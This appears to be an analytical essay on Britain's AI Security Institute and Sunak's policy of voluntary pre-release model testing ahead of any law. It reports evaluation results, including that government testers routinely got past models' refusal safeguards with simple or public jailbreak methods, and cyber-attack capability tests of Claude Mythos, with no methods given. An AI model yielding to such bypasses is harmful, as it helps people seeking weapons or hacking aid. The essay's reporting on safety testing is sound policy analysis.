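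The written record supports the weaker reading. Nobody has produced a text in which OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta agreed to give AISI a model before release. The companies did not publicly deny an agreement, but this is only weak evidence of an informal understanding, since a company negotiating with AISI had little to gain from contradicting the Prime Minister who had founded it. Sunak and Hogarth did tell the public that the companies had agreed to testing before release, and the companies benefited from that impression for several months without living up to it.

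### What AISI had tested by the summer of 2024

In his February report, Hogarth said that AISI had started pre-deployment testing "on models from leading AI companies". The Financial Times reported at about the same time that AISI had access to Google's unreleased Gemini Ultra. In May, on the eve of the Seoul summit, UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) mentioned pre-deployment tests on only one model, "a frontier model", and did not name it or its developer. It also said that AISI had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies and would say more in due course. None of this contradicts Politico's account, and the progress report matches that account exactly if the model was Google's.

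On the same day, AISI published its first results, in UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. In April it had tested five language models that their developers had already released, and it referred to them by colours so that readers could not identify them. The tests covered four areas:

- Chemistry and biology. AISI put more than 600 private questions to the models, and most of them answered about as well as experts with doctorates or relevant work experience, who had web search and up to an hour for each question.
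- Hacking. The strongest models solved more than half of a set of puzzles meant for high-school students, but made little headway on those for university students.
- Acting without supervision. Two models completed between 20% and 40% of software tasks that would take a human expert less than an hour. Neither completed any of the longer tasks, which could take up to 20 hours.
- Safeguards. AISI attacked four of the models with simple methods for getting around their refusals. Each of the four gave in at least once in five attempts on almost every harmful question.

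The last finding was the most important for policy because it meant the companies' protections were weak on products anyone could use. AISI had reached it with standard queries through the companies' programming interfaces, which software customers also use, so the finding required very little of what Sunak had announced. AISI gave each developer the detailed findings on its own model and told the public that its work provided no assurance that any model was "safe" or "unsafe".

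The Ada Lovelace Institute considered this level of access a serious limitation even when AISI got a model early. Its researchers, who had spoken to dozens of people working on evaluations, reported that evaluators could usually send prompts to a model but could not inspect the data behind it, which made unforeseen abilities hard to rule out. They also warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which AISI tests one version of a model and the company sells another with different safety features.

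In June, Anthropic gave AISI a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, something it had not done in March, and AISI shared its results with the American institute. A forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, quotes Anthropic's announcement and argues that AISI must have had the shallowest possible access, since Anthropic would have mentioned anything better. Anthropic's silence is weak evidence on its own. The post's comparison with Google DeepMind is stronger evidence, because DeepMind had publicly said that it let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. Testers who cannot do this may miss a dangerous ability that users eventually find after months of trying.

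### The joint tests of late 2024

In the autumn of 2024, after Sunak had left office, AISI came closest to the arrangement he had described. It and its American counterpart tested two models together before release and published reports on both. They had access to an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a "limited period" and gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model on 22 October, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirms the joint test.

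AISI found that the upgraded model solved 36% of apprentice-level hacking challenges, compared with 29% for the best older model. It also solved 47% of general reasoning tasks, compared with 35% for the best older model. AISI could routinely get around the model's safeguards with both public and private methods, and the American institute got around them in most cases with public methods alone. The institutes noted that a company may have other defences against misuse, and that these results alone could not determine the model's risks. Anthropic went ahead with the release. The public learned of the findings on 19 November, four weeks after the release, but AISI withheld everything it had found on biology.

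The same institutes tested OpenAI's o1, again for a limited period before release. OpenAI released it on 5 December, and the institutes published their results on 18 December. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* illustrates the Ada Lovelace Institute's worry about versions, though it does not show a deliberate switch. The version the institutes received had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers, so the testers had to build workarounds. It scored 36% on AISI's apprentice-level hacking challenges, ten points below the best older model. Readers cannot tell how much of that gap came from the unfinished version's faults rather than the model's ability. The testers wrote that a better-optimised version might do better on many of the tests, and they made no claims about any other version. AISI again kept its biology findings private.

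In November 2024, Oliver Ilott and Jade Leung, AISI's director and chief technology officer, reported in *Our First Year* that it had evaluated 16 models. The companies that had worked with AISI on their most advanced models included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the three that Sunak had named in June 2023. Ilott and Leung stressed that the tests were not "government safety certificates" and that AISI could not publish everything because the results often contained sensitive material. They did not say how many of the 16 models AISI had seen before release.

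### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The next dispute was over Google DeepMind, which had been the most cooperative company in April 2024. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as a "preview", without a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. It published a six-page card three weeks later and a longer report in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, Fortune).

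The letter, which the campaign group PauseAI published, complained that Google had released its safety information late and in too little detail, and that it had refused to confirm whether AISI had tested the model. Google replied that its models went through rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception.

If that is right, Google did give access in this case but failed to disclose it for about five months. Its answer still leaves out the date of the test, which matters because of the word "preview". A company that treats a preview as something short of deployment can let millions of people use a model, give it to AISI afterwards, and still describe the test as pre-deployment. The lawmakers evidently saw this problem, since they asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, and to name the outside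 testers for every release, with the dates of their tests. Neither the Bletchley statement nor the government's announcement of the Seoul commitments specifies when deployment begins.

Companies had similar freedom to decide which models counted as "frontier". Nolan also reported that OpenAI had declined to publish a safety report on GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", given that the company's own reasoning models did better on many tests. The Seoul commitments apply to frontier models, so a company can avoid them for a new product by deciding that it is not a frontier model.

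### Claude Mythos

The best case for voluntary access comes from April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in computer networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Star. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement.

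AISI concluded that Mythos was "a step up over previous frontier models" in an area where abilities were already improving fast. Mythos did much better in simulated attacks that require many steps in sequence. In further tests in May, AISI reported the first success by any model on the second of its two simulated networks, in three of ten attempts. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* observed that AISI's assessment helped to balance claims that Mythos was mere marketing against claims that it marked a major shift. Here AISI played the role Sunak had described in 2023. A government body checked a company's statement about a dangerous model, and the public could read the result within a week.

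Two years earlier, Anthropic had released Claude 3 without letting AISI test it. Its reasons for changing are not public, but AISI had become much more useful in the meantime. It had about 100 employees and £360 million of public money, and was much larger than its American counterpart. A developer worried about what its model could do to computer networks had good reason to want AISI's opinion.

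Mythos is also an unusual case to generalise from. Anthropic had already decided to withhold the model, so giving it to AISI did not delay a launch or reduce sales. Anthropic chose which governments to include, and Britain's was the only one outside the United States to receive the model. Britain received access because of its reputation and skill, and had no right to the next model. The Mythos case also did not change the limits on how deeply AISI could examine models. AISI's researchers still did not receive information about how companies trained their top models, and AISI still shared much of its work only with certain government agencies and companies.

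### How often access came

| Model | Release | AISI's access | What AISI published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | Unreleased when press reports appeared in February 2024 | Before release | No report naming the model |
| Claude 3 (Anthropic) | March 2024 | None before release, according to Politico | No report naming the model |
| Five anonymised models | Already public by April 2024 | After release | Results by colour, 20 May 2024 |
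| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | Near-final version before release | No separate report |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 22 October 2024 | "Limited period" before release | Joint report on 19 November 2024, without British biology findings |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 5 December 2024 | "Limited period" before release | Joint report on 18 December 2024, without British biology findings |
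| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025, as a preview | Google says AISI tested it, but gave no date | No report naming the model |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | Version from before release | Findings on the model's alignment, 26 November 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Announced in April 2026 but withheld from the public | While Anthropic withheld it | Findings on hacking, six days after the announcement |

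The table leaves out tests of some later models and of the safeguards around them, but it shows fairly clearly that access before release was rare in the first half of 2024 and became common at three companies from that autumn. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of its publications up to late October 2026, also records continuing voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI on security and a research agreement with Google DeepMind. Microsoft became a partner in May 2026, two and a half years after Bletchley, for work that includes testing high-risk abilities. The list contains no report on a named model from Meta, Amazon, Mistral, Inflection or xAI, all of which took part in the Bletchley session, though AISI may have tested their models without listing a report.

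AISI's published reports are a misleading basis for ranking companies by the access they gave. Google was the first company to give AISI pre-release access, but none of the published reports covers a named Gemini model. Anthropic at first failed to give access, but the public later learned more about its tests than about any other company's.

Outsiders cannot calculate a compliance rate because they do not know how many of the models companies released were ones AISI wanted to test. AISI does not publish its requests or the companies' refusals. The terms on which it receives unreleased models are also private, including how many days a "limited period" lasts, whether a company may object to a publication, and what notice it must give. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how to get weapons advice out of a model would help people seeking to build weapons. That does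 not justify withholding how many days AISI had to test a model or whether a company had refused its request for one.

The public record also contains no case in which a company delayed a release because of AISI's findings. If there were one, it would most likely involve safeguards. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that every system AISI had tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass, although protections were improving and varied between companies. Companies had still released such systems, as they were entitled to do.

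AISI may also have influenced companies in ways that are harder to see. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the British and American institutes tested several versions of the filters that block dangerous requests on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment, and Anthropic used their findings to strengthen its defences. (CAISI is the new name of the American institute.) A company that repairs a fault in this way has no need to delay its launch, so outsiders learn of the repair mainly when the company chooses to describe it. A company that received the same findings and did nothing would have no reason to mention it.

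## The case that testing first and legislating later was coherent

AISI could test only the models that companies chose to show it, and it did not get regular access to models before their release until after Sunak had left office. Critics who call this policy incoherent may mean that the domestic and international policies contradicted each other, that neither helped the other, or that the two together did too little about the dangers Sunak described. These complaints need separate answers, because two policies can be consistent and still be inadequate.

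### One policy for uses, another for models

The charge that the two policies contradicted each other is the weakest, because they dealt with different things. Under the white paper, regulators oversaw uses of AI such as lending, hiring and diagnosis. The taskforce, and then AISI, studied what the most advanced models could do before anyone had put them to a particular use. The FCA could keep supervising banks' algorithms while AISI tested chatbots for knowledge of weapons. Since AISI was not a regulator, ministers could set it up without reversing their decision not to create a new AI regulator.

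The UK government made this division explicit in its consultation response of February 2024. It still thought regulating uses was more effective for "the large majority of AI systems". It treated the most capable general-purpose models as an exception, relying on AISI and voluntary measures for the time being. The government gave this account rather late, but it fairly describes what the two policies did.

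Peter Kyle, Labour's shadow technology minister, made a different complaint after Bletchley. Ritchie and colleagues recount that he attacked an "inaction man" Prime Minister who had told the public about national security risks "which could end our way of life" and then declined to hurry. Kyle was arguing that the remedy was too small for the danger, and the division between uses and models does not answer that objection.

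It is less clear whether each policy helped the other. Testing was supposed to inform legislation. The government wrote in its response that AISI would provide "foundational insights" for regulation, and that voluntary measures would let officials "test and learn what works" before they adapted the rules. The regulatory policy did much less to support testing. If AISI found a dangerous ability, it would discuss safeguards with the developer and work with the government's existing "regulatory architecture", which the government admitted covered these models least.

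If AISI had discovered that an unreleased model could guide a novice through making a toxin, and the developer had disagreed with the finding, AISI could have told ministers. Ministers could then have called the developer's chief executive, but no regulator could have taken over the case.

### Sunak's argument

Sunak gave his reasons for this order of events at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023. Set out as premises, they run roughly as follows:

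1. Companies should not be the only judges of their own models. Even they do not always know what a model could become capable of, and they are competing to build the best ones quickest.
2. Only governments can properly assess risks to national security.
3. Nobody can write sensible laws for something they do not yet fully understand.
4. Regulating early would stifle innovation, which British governments should presume in favour of encouraging.
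5. The leading companies had already given Britain privileged access to their models.

He concluded that Britain should first build the capacity to test models inside government. The speech left open what would come next, but when reporters asked about regulation afterwards, Sunak said that the government should "first build the understanding" and then "move to something more practical down the line", according to City AM's *Rishi Sunak* (2023).

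Sunak's points about self-assessment and national security are reasons to test, while those about understanding and innovation are reasons to delay a law. He could recommend testing without a law only because he believed the companies were already cooperating. If they were not, testing would have required a law, and his reasons for testing would have conflicted with his reasons for delay.

### Marking homework by consent

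Hardly anyone argues that AI companies should be the only ones to check their own products. But under the voluntary system, each company decided whether and when to let AISI test its models. Sunak distrusted self-assessment partly because companies were racing each other. The same race gives a company a reason to refuse AISI the extra two weeks that a thorough test requires, so voluntary access is least reliable where outside testing matters most.

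The government partly conceded this in its response, writing that "commercial incentives are not always aligned with the public good" and that voluntary arrangements would be much harder to govern if more firms built highly capable systems. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, went further on the day of the speech. She said in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023) that the history of car safety showed no industry can regulate itself, and that technology executives were the wrong people to advise governments on regulation because of their conflicts of interest.

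Sunak gave his fullest reply in May 2026 in *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of the podcast hosted by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. He said he had taken care to make clear that the institute was a technical body and not a regulator, and that this was "key to buying the trust of the labs". He said the companies knew that AISI would not use their models as "a stick to beat them". On this view, AISI could get access to the models only if the companies consented, and a government that had started by threatening them would have learned less.

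Jack Clark of Anthropic gave the best testimony to the quality of Sunak's AISI. In remarks that Ritchie and colleagues quote, he said he would once have expected a government testing body to go "extraordinarily wrong", but found that AISI "moves as quickly as a tech startup" and begins large-scale tests as soon as Anthropic gives it access. Clark was not a neutral witness, because AISI tested his company's models and the company had released Claude 3 without a British test beforehand. But he had little reason to exaggerate AISI's speed, and a slow institute would have been a good excuse for a company that did not want to cooperate. His praise is evidence that testing first produced expertise quickly, but it doesn't show what AISI could do when a company refused to cooperate.

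Later events seem to support Sunak's claim about trust. By the summer of 2026 AISI was receiving models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others before release, under voluntary agreements, as Paul Sandle reported for Reuters. But access became common in the autumn of 2024, just after Labour had won an election promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Companies that wanted to persuade the new government that it did not need a law had good reason to cooperate with AISI. We cannot tell from the record whether they cooperated because there was no law or because there might soon be one.

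In October 2023, Sunak overstated the UK's access when he said that companies had "already trusted the UK with privileged access". The public record contained only the June promise of "early or priority access". Six months later, three of the four main developers had reportedly still not given AISI a model before release.

### What only a government can judge

The national security premise is sound, though limited. Intelligence agencies know things about weapons programmes and hostile hackers that they cannot share with a company, so a company testing whether its model would help such people is partly guessing. Sunak told Smith that a testing body should at least have links to government, for "democratic legitimacy" and so that it could draw on what the security services know. In May 2026 he told the New York Times, in the article The Star republished, that checking the companies' work was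 "the job of democratic institutions".

The premise that only a government can judge whether a model endangers national security is a very good reason for having AISI, but it is also the hardest to reconcile with voluntary testing. A company that releases a model without showing it to a government is making a judgement that, on Sunak's own account, it cannot make properly. In the same passage of the 2023 speech, he said that only nation states have "the power and legitimacy" to keep their people safe, and AISI had a claim to legitimacy but no legal power.

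One can reply that a government should learn to assess models before it gains power over them, since a ministry that cannot tell a dangerous model from a harmless one would misuse a right to block releases. This argument supports delaying a veto for AISI, but it does not justify denying AISI the right to inspect models.

### Does a law have to wait for understanding?

Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute rejected Sunak's premise that AI was too poorly understood for sensible laws. He called it "overly bleak" and said it ignored a great deal of recent research on how AI works and how to reduce its social and ethical risks. He also thought Sunak had the order wrong, because legislators can start from the values they want to protect and require new technology to respect them, as the EU did with automated processing in its 1995 Data Protection Directive and as non-discrimination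 laws do. He argued that a government that waits to see what companies build lets them set the direction, and can only react to harms without questioning the business models that produce them.

Mittelstadt's examples work best for harms, such as racial discrimination, that a legislator can describe without knowing anything about the technology. The dangers AISI studied are different. Parliament could have declared that no model may help a terrorist make a pathogen, but in 2023 nobody could say which score on which test showed that a model was safe to release. The government admitted in its response that existing techniques might not justify calling any system "safe". Sunak was right that a detailed safety standard would have been premature.

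But laws can do more than set standards. Officials need to know what makes a model dangerous before they can set a safety standard, but they can require a company to announce that it is training a very large model, or to let AISI examine one, before they know that. Such requirements would have produced some of the understanding that Sunak wanted to wait for. He reasoned that because Britain could not yet write good safety rules, it could not yet write good laws. He did not consider laws of this kind, although his own officials had raised the possibility of compulsory reporting in the white paper seven months earlier.

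President Biden responded differently to the same uncertainty, signing an executive order on 30 October 2023, four days after Sunak's speech, that required American developers of systems more advanced than any then in existence to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer, shared Sunak's doubts but not his conclusion. He thought there was little to gain from thinking about long-term risks without data, and wanted independent researchers to study the dangerous behaviour of driverless taxis in San Francisco. If the taxi companies would not hand over the data, he said, "there may be a need for regulation".

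Sunak could reply that any duty needs a threshold to settle which companies it binds, and that a threshold can go out of date. The government had largely answered this by February 2024, when it proposed combining the computing power used in training with the results of tests for risky abilities, and wrote that the two together predicted a model's abilities "reasonably well" for the time being. A better reply is that compulsion can make companies less cooperative. A company under a legal duty may hand the matter to its lawyers and do the minimum, instead of lending its engineers and explaining its model's quirks as a willing company would. That is a real drawback, though a duty only to tell the government about a model would hardly stop a company from offering more.

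### The precedent of embryo research

Parliament has legislated for a poorly understood technology before. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, was born in Britain in 1978. A committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock reported on the subject in 1984, and Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990. Nobody knew then where embryo research would lead. Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was born in 1996, and scientists first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998.

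The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 set a few firm limits and left the rest to a new authority. Anyone who wanted to create or keep a human embryo outside the body needed a licence from it. No licence could allow anyone to keep an embryo beyond 14 days, or beyond the appearance of the first trace of a body plan if that came sooner. Ministers could add new research purposes with Parliament's approval, as they did for stem cells in 2001. The Act became dated and Parliament revised it heavily in 2008, but it had given Britain a regulator with inspectors and records while the science was still developing.

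The comparison fails in several ways. The 14-day limit on embryo research was a clear line, and nobody has found an equally clear one in the abilities of an AI model. Parliament was mostly settling a moral disagreement about embryos, while Sunak was uncertain about facts. The clinics were in Britain, where inspectors could visit them and patients would still need them. OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models in the United States and could, at some cost, keep them out of Britain.

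Sunak's defenders could cite the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 as a precedent for testing first and legislating later. It came twelve years after the first IVF birth, and from 1985 a voluntary body set up by the Medical Research Council and the obstetricians' professional college licensed the work in the meantime. But that body was filling in for a statutory authority that the Warnock committee had already recommended, whereas Sunak's voluntary stage began with no statutory authority planned. The Act shows that Parliament can give an institution legal powers to learn about a technology well before anyone knows what the technology will become, though it does not prove that Britain should have licensed AI models in 2023.

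### What would a law have cost?

Sunak said his claim about innovation was partly one of principle. After the speech, he cited as evidence Britain's success in "technology, life sciences and financial services", which he credited to proportionate regulation. Life sciences and finance are odd examples for an argument against a new law, because they are among the most closely regulated industries in the country, with regulators that can keep a drug or a bank off the market.

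Other evidence is mixed, and most of it concerns broad regulation of AI, not a narrow duty on a few developers. Donelan wrote in the response that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the British approach, as might be expected of companies that a frontier law would bind. ITPro's *Rishi Sunak’s stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses*, a report on the speech, made the opposite case for firms that use AI, arguing that clear regulation would help workforces adopt consistent practices. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, accepted that hasty rules could go out of date, but warned that innovation "may also suffer due to a lack of regulatory certainty for businesses".

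The EU became Sunak's main example of what to avoid. In 2026 he told Smith that its AI Act was a "multi-hundred page, top-down approach" to a technology in its early days, and that the EU itself had come to see the mistake. He said Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote a report on European competitiveness, wanted parts of the EU's Act watered down or paused. This is a reasonable argument against copying the EU, but a weak one against a short Act requiring a handful of very rich companies to tell AISI about their newest models.

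Matthias Holweg, who teaches operations management at Oxford, expected companies to comply with one global standard, probably the EU's, and called whatever Britain decided "quite frankly irrelevant to most AI operators". If he was right, light regulation won Britain few advantages, and a British law would have changed little by itself.

The UK government had moderated its position by February 2024. In the response, it set out what it called a "pro-innovation case" for binding requirements on the small number of organisations that build highly capable general-purpose systems. It now maintained only that a premature rule might stifle innovation, not that any such rule would. None of these sources estimates the cost of a duty to notify or give access, so the concern about innovation is a much better reason to be careful about what a law contains than to have no law.

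### The government's conditions for legislating

In the response, the government also accepted that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country once understanding of risk has matured". It expected all countries to want binding rules on the design, development and deployment of the most powerful general-purpose systems, and it outlined what British rules might contain, including openness about training data, risk management and standards of corporate governance. Ministers had called specific action on foundation models premature in March 2023, but eleven months later they were discussing whom a law should cover.

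They also set conditions for binding measures. The government would consider them only if it concluded that its existing safeguards were no longer adequate and its existing legal powers were insufficient, and if it had identified targeted interventions that would work. It would also have to lack confidence that "all relevant parties" would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and be confident that a law would reduce risk significantly "without unduly dampening innovation and competition".

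| Condition | Could anyone check it? | Position in spring 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing safeguards are no longer adequate | Only with a definition of "adequate", which the government did not give | The government had written that its framework might miss significant risks and leave developers unaccountable |
| Officials have identified targeted interventions | Yes, if they published a proposal | Officials had listed possible duties and a way to set thresholds, but had not chosen between them |
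| Voluntary measures will not work for all relevant parties | Yes, from a record of requests and refusals, which the government did not publish | Politico reported that three main developers had not given AISI models before release |
| Existing legal powers are not enough | Yes, from a review of regulators' powers | The government had conceded much of this and was awaiting regulators' plans |
| A law would cut risk without undue harm to innovation | Hardly, before anyone has tried such a law | No published estimate |

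By May 2024, one could have argued that Britain had met most of the conditions on a generous reading, or that it never would on a strict one. The last condition is the main obstacle, because a government seldom knows how a law will affect innovation until it or another country has passed one. That condition allows the government to invoke Sunak's premise about understanding again even after testing has produced evidence. The government was also the only judge of whether all five conditions had been met. It summed up the policy by promising to legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do", a standard that applies to any law.

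*Rishi bides his time on AI*, Politico's newsletter by Manancourt, Bristow and Clarke on the morning of publication, made the same criticism more bluntly. It said ministers had put forward a series of questions but no "tests or thresholds that would trigger legislation", and had so hedged the idea of binding rules that Britain was roughly where it had been ten months before. Officials did at least ask the right questions: which obligations developers should bear, when it might be necessary to pause developing a model, and whether some abilities should restrict a company's freedom to publish a model openly. They promised a series of expert discussion papers on the answers.

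Governments don't write automatic triggers for legislation, and a numerical one for AI would probably have become outdated. Manancourt and colleagues themselves thought that waiting "might not be the worst approach", since Britain could watch the EU struggle to enforce its new Act. Ministers were also under pressure from the other side, as a House of Lords committee had accused them the week before of caring too much about AI safety and too little about innovation.

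Still, testing first risked leaving the law behind the technology. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the newsletter that a government needs a year or longer to pass a law on AI, and that ChatGPT and similar systems had gone from a research niche to mass use in about that time. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, had raised the same concern in the week of Sunak's speech. In PoliticsHome's *AI Minister Warns Regulation Must Move Faster Than Online Safety Bill*, he said that the government had to draw up AI safety rules more quickly than it had passed its law on online harms, or the technology would have "moved on". If a law takes a year or more, a government that begins work only once it understands the risk will always act on old information. Sunak's order of events made sense only if officials were preparing the law while AISI was testing.

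### Drafting in April 2024

In mid-April 2024, Bloomberg's *UK starts drafting AI regulations for most powerful models* (2024), following a story in the Financial Times, cited people familiar with the matter who said that officials in Donelan's department were in the early stages of devising legislation on the most powerful language models. When asked, Sunak's spokesman, Dave Pares, said that Britain was in no "rush" but had "always been clear" that every country would eventually have to legislate on AI, though the government had not said so plainly until February.

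Reports gave few details of what the law would do. According to City AM's *UK government set to speed up regulation of AI models*, developers of the most advanced models would have to share their algorithms with the government and prove that they had carried out safety tests. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) noted speculation that the government might make the existing voluntary testing agreements compulsory. Officials were separately considering changing copyright law to let people and companies opt out of having models trained on their work.

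These reports are the best evidence that Sunak sincerely intended to legislate later. If they were accurate, officials were considering a law within six months of AISI's launch, one that would fix the main weakness of the testing stage. But the sources were anonymous, the proposals were undeveloped, and Bloomberg's sources said no bill was imminent. They expected the government to wait for France's AI summit before opening a consultation.

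That summit took place in February 2025. The government had taken more than ten months to respond to its previous consultation on AI, and Birtwistle estimated that a bill would take a year or more. At that pace, Britain would have had a law on frontier AI in late 2026 at the earliest, more than three and a half years after the white paper. Sunak called the election five weeks after the reports appeared, so nobody can know whether he would have kept to that timetable.

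### Sunak's view after leaving office

Sunak has since described the absence of a law more as the aim of the policy than as a stage in it. In November 2025 he told the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate" (Olson 2025, *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*). He said companies such as OpenAI were "working really well" with the security researchers in London who tested their models. By contrast, his government had said in its consultation response that it expected every country to legislate eventually.

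Six months later, after Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos from the public, his position had shifted again. He defended the old arrangement to Smith as "the sweet spot" between safety and growth, and said companies had agreed at Bletchley to share models before deployment, a promise that is not in the published statement. But he also said "we probably can't just have an ad hoc approach to this anymore". As a "bare minimum", he wanted developers of the most capable models, those above a set threshold, to submit them to an authorised, independent expert body that would assess the risks.

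Sunak spoke of "guidelines" and "guardrails" and never quite called for an Act. Yet a rule about who must submit a model, and to whom, is very close to the duty his government had declined to create. In *Rishi Sunak On AI*, an interview for The House magazine, he told Francis Elliott that he also wished he had "spoken to the country more" about the changes AI would bring.

Sunak now advises both Microsoft and Anthropic, and Elliott describes him as "paid to keep the regulators at bay". But his interests do not all lie in opposing regulation, because Anthropic already submits its models to AISI and might lose little from a rule that made its rivals do the same.

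His explanation of AISI's success is also a problem for the plan to legislate later. If companies shared their models because nobody could use AISI against them, a law would put that trust at risk, and Britain would have more to lose with each year of good access. By December 2026, three years after the Royal Society speech, ministers were making a similar argument against the step that testing was supposed to prepare for. Jonathan Reynolds, the Labour business secretary, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*).

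In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, an essay addressed to Andy Burnham, who became Prime Minister in 2026, Oliver Ritchie proposes compulsory testing before release and complains that Britain has "stronger safety standards for sandwiches than for AI models". He points out that most frontier developers have already accepted suitable principles in the Seoul commitments, so a law could largely hold them to what they signed. This should reassure a government worried about companies that already bring their models to AISI. It is less reassuring about Meta, which signed at Seoul a month after Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, had said that AI companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction.

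## Whether people in Britain found the position credible

Sunak's government needed both the public and the AI companies to believe it. It told the public that the state was now checking the most powerful AI models, so nobody had to take the companies' word for their safety. It also let the companies understand that a law might follow if voluntary testing failed, though it never called this a threat. The public had reason to believe the government if AISI could see the models and act on what it found. For the companies, the threat was credible if refusing AISI made a law more likely, and soon enough to matter to them.

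### Why voluntary schemes need a threat behind them

Political scientists had studied this kind of threat in other industries. In a 2008 article on self-regulation in the European paper and plastics industries, Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert found that the prospect of legislation did much to persuade companies to make voluntary agreements. Scholars call this the "shadow of hierarchy", meaning that companies regulate themselves more willingly when the government could regulate them instead.

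Roughly, the threat of a law gives a company reason to cooperate when cooperating costs less than the expected saving, which is the cost of the law multiplied by how much cooperating reduces the chance of it passing. If a law would cost the company £10 million, and cooperating would cut the chance of it passing from 30% to 10%, the company should be willing to spend up to £2 million on cooperating.

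Companies have more reason to cooperate the more their cooperation reduces the chance of legislation. If a law will come whatever they do, they have no reason to cooperate, except perhaps to influence what goes into it. A law that cannot arrive for several years also gives them very little reason to cooperate. Each company may hope that its rivals will do enough to keep ministers content, but relying on rivals is harder with only a handful of frontier developers, because ministers can easily see who has refused.

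The comparison with paper and plastics is limited because those companies had factories and customers across Europe, and the EU could legislate for its whole market. Britain is a smaller market, and most frontier developers were American, so a British threat to legislate would have been fairly weak even if every company had believed it. Companies may also cooperate for other reasons, such as wanting AISI's opinion of a model that worries them.

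### How far ministers weakened the threat

In July 2023 Sunak told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister, that "we can probably do lots of this without legislation". He said the initial stages might only require the government to get access to the models and evaluate them. In October, at the Royal Society, he said Britain would not rush to regulate, and he did not warn companies of any consequences if they refused to cooperate.

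Donelan further weakened the threat of legislation on 13 December, when she gave evidence to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) hearing. She confirmed that the government planned no AI bill in that session of Parliament, the last before the election. She explained that a British law takes about a year to pass on average and that the next set of models would arrive within six months. This was a fair reason for setting up AISI first, but it also meant every developer knew that no new British AI law would apply to the model it was about to release.

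Donelan added that "every Government will have to legislate eventually". She meant this as reassurance that ministers were not afraid to legislate, but it did not strengthen the threat, because she was predicting a law at some unknown date however well the companies behaved, which made p and q equal in the sum above.

The consultation response of February 2024 partly fixed this. One of its five conditions for a law was about whether voluntary measures were working, so a company that refused to cooperate with AISI could in principle bring a law closer. But the threat of a law was still weak, because ministers set no date and also had to be satisfied on the other four conditions.

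If the companies had little fear of a law, one would expect the lack of access that Politico reported two months later, although AISI's inexperience probably explains some of it.

By then companies had more reason to worry about the Labour Party, which was far ahead in the opinion polls. Peter Kyle, who had attacked Sunak's inaction after Bletchley, told the BBC in February 2024 that Labour would replace the voluntary testing arrangement with a statutory code and make companies share their test results. His complaint was that a company could refuse AISI without consequence.

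Kyle's record has since made the threat look less credible. In a February 2025 statement as technology secretary, printed under his name in Hansard (2025), he wrote about the need to protect users and deal with threats to the security of AI systems. The UK Parliament version of the statement repeats Labour's manifesto promise to bind the leading developers by law. In July 2025 Ritchie and colleagues wrote that the government had not yet kept that promise. Labour's failure to legislate does not refute Kyle's criticism of Sunak, but it suggests that companies that discounted British threats in 2024 judged the country correctly.

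### Greg Clark's committee and the missing bill

Some of Sunak's most persistent critics in Parliament were from his own party. Greg Clark, a Conservative former cabinet minister, chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, and six of its eleven members were Conservatives. In its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (August 2023), the committee accepted that working through existing regulators was a sensible start. But the MPs thought the white paper was already at risk of falling behind the technology, and they asked for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in that November's King's Speech, which would set out the government's programme for the coming year.

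The committee expected the new parliamentary session to be the last before the general election, and did not expect a new government to pass a law before late 2025, nearly three years after the white paper. It warned that by then other countries' rules, above all the EU's AI Act, might have become the standard everyone followed. It therefore told Sunak that a bill would "help, not hinder" his ambition to make Britain a leader in governing AI.

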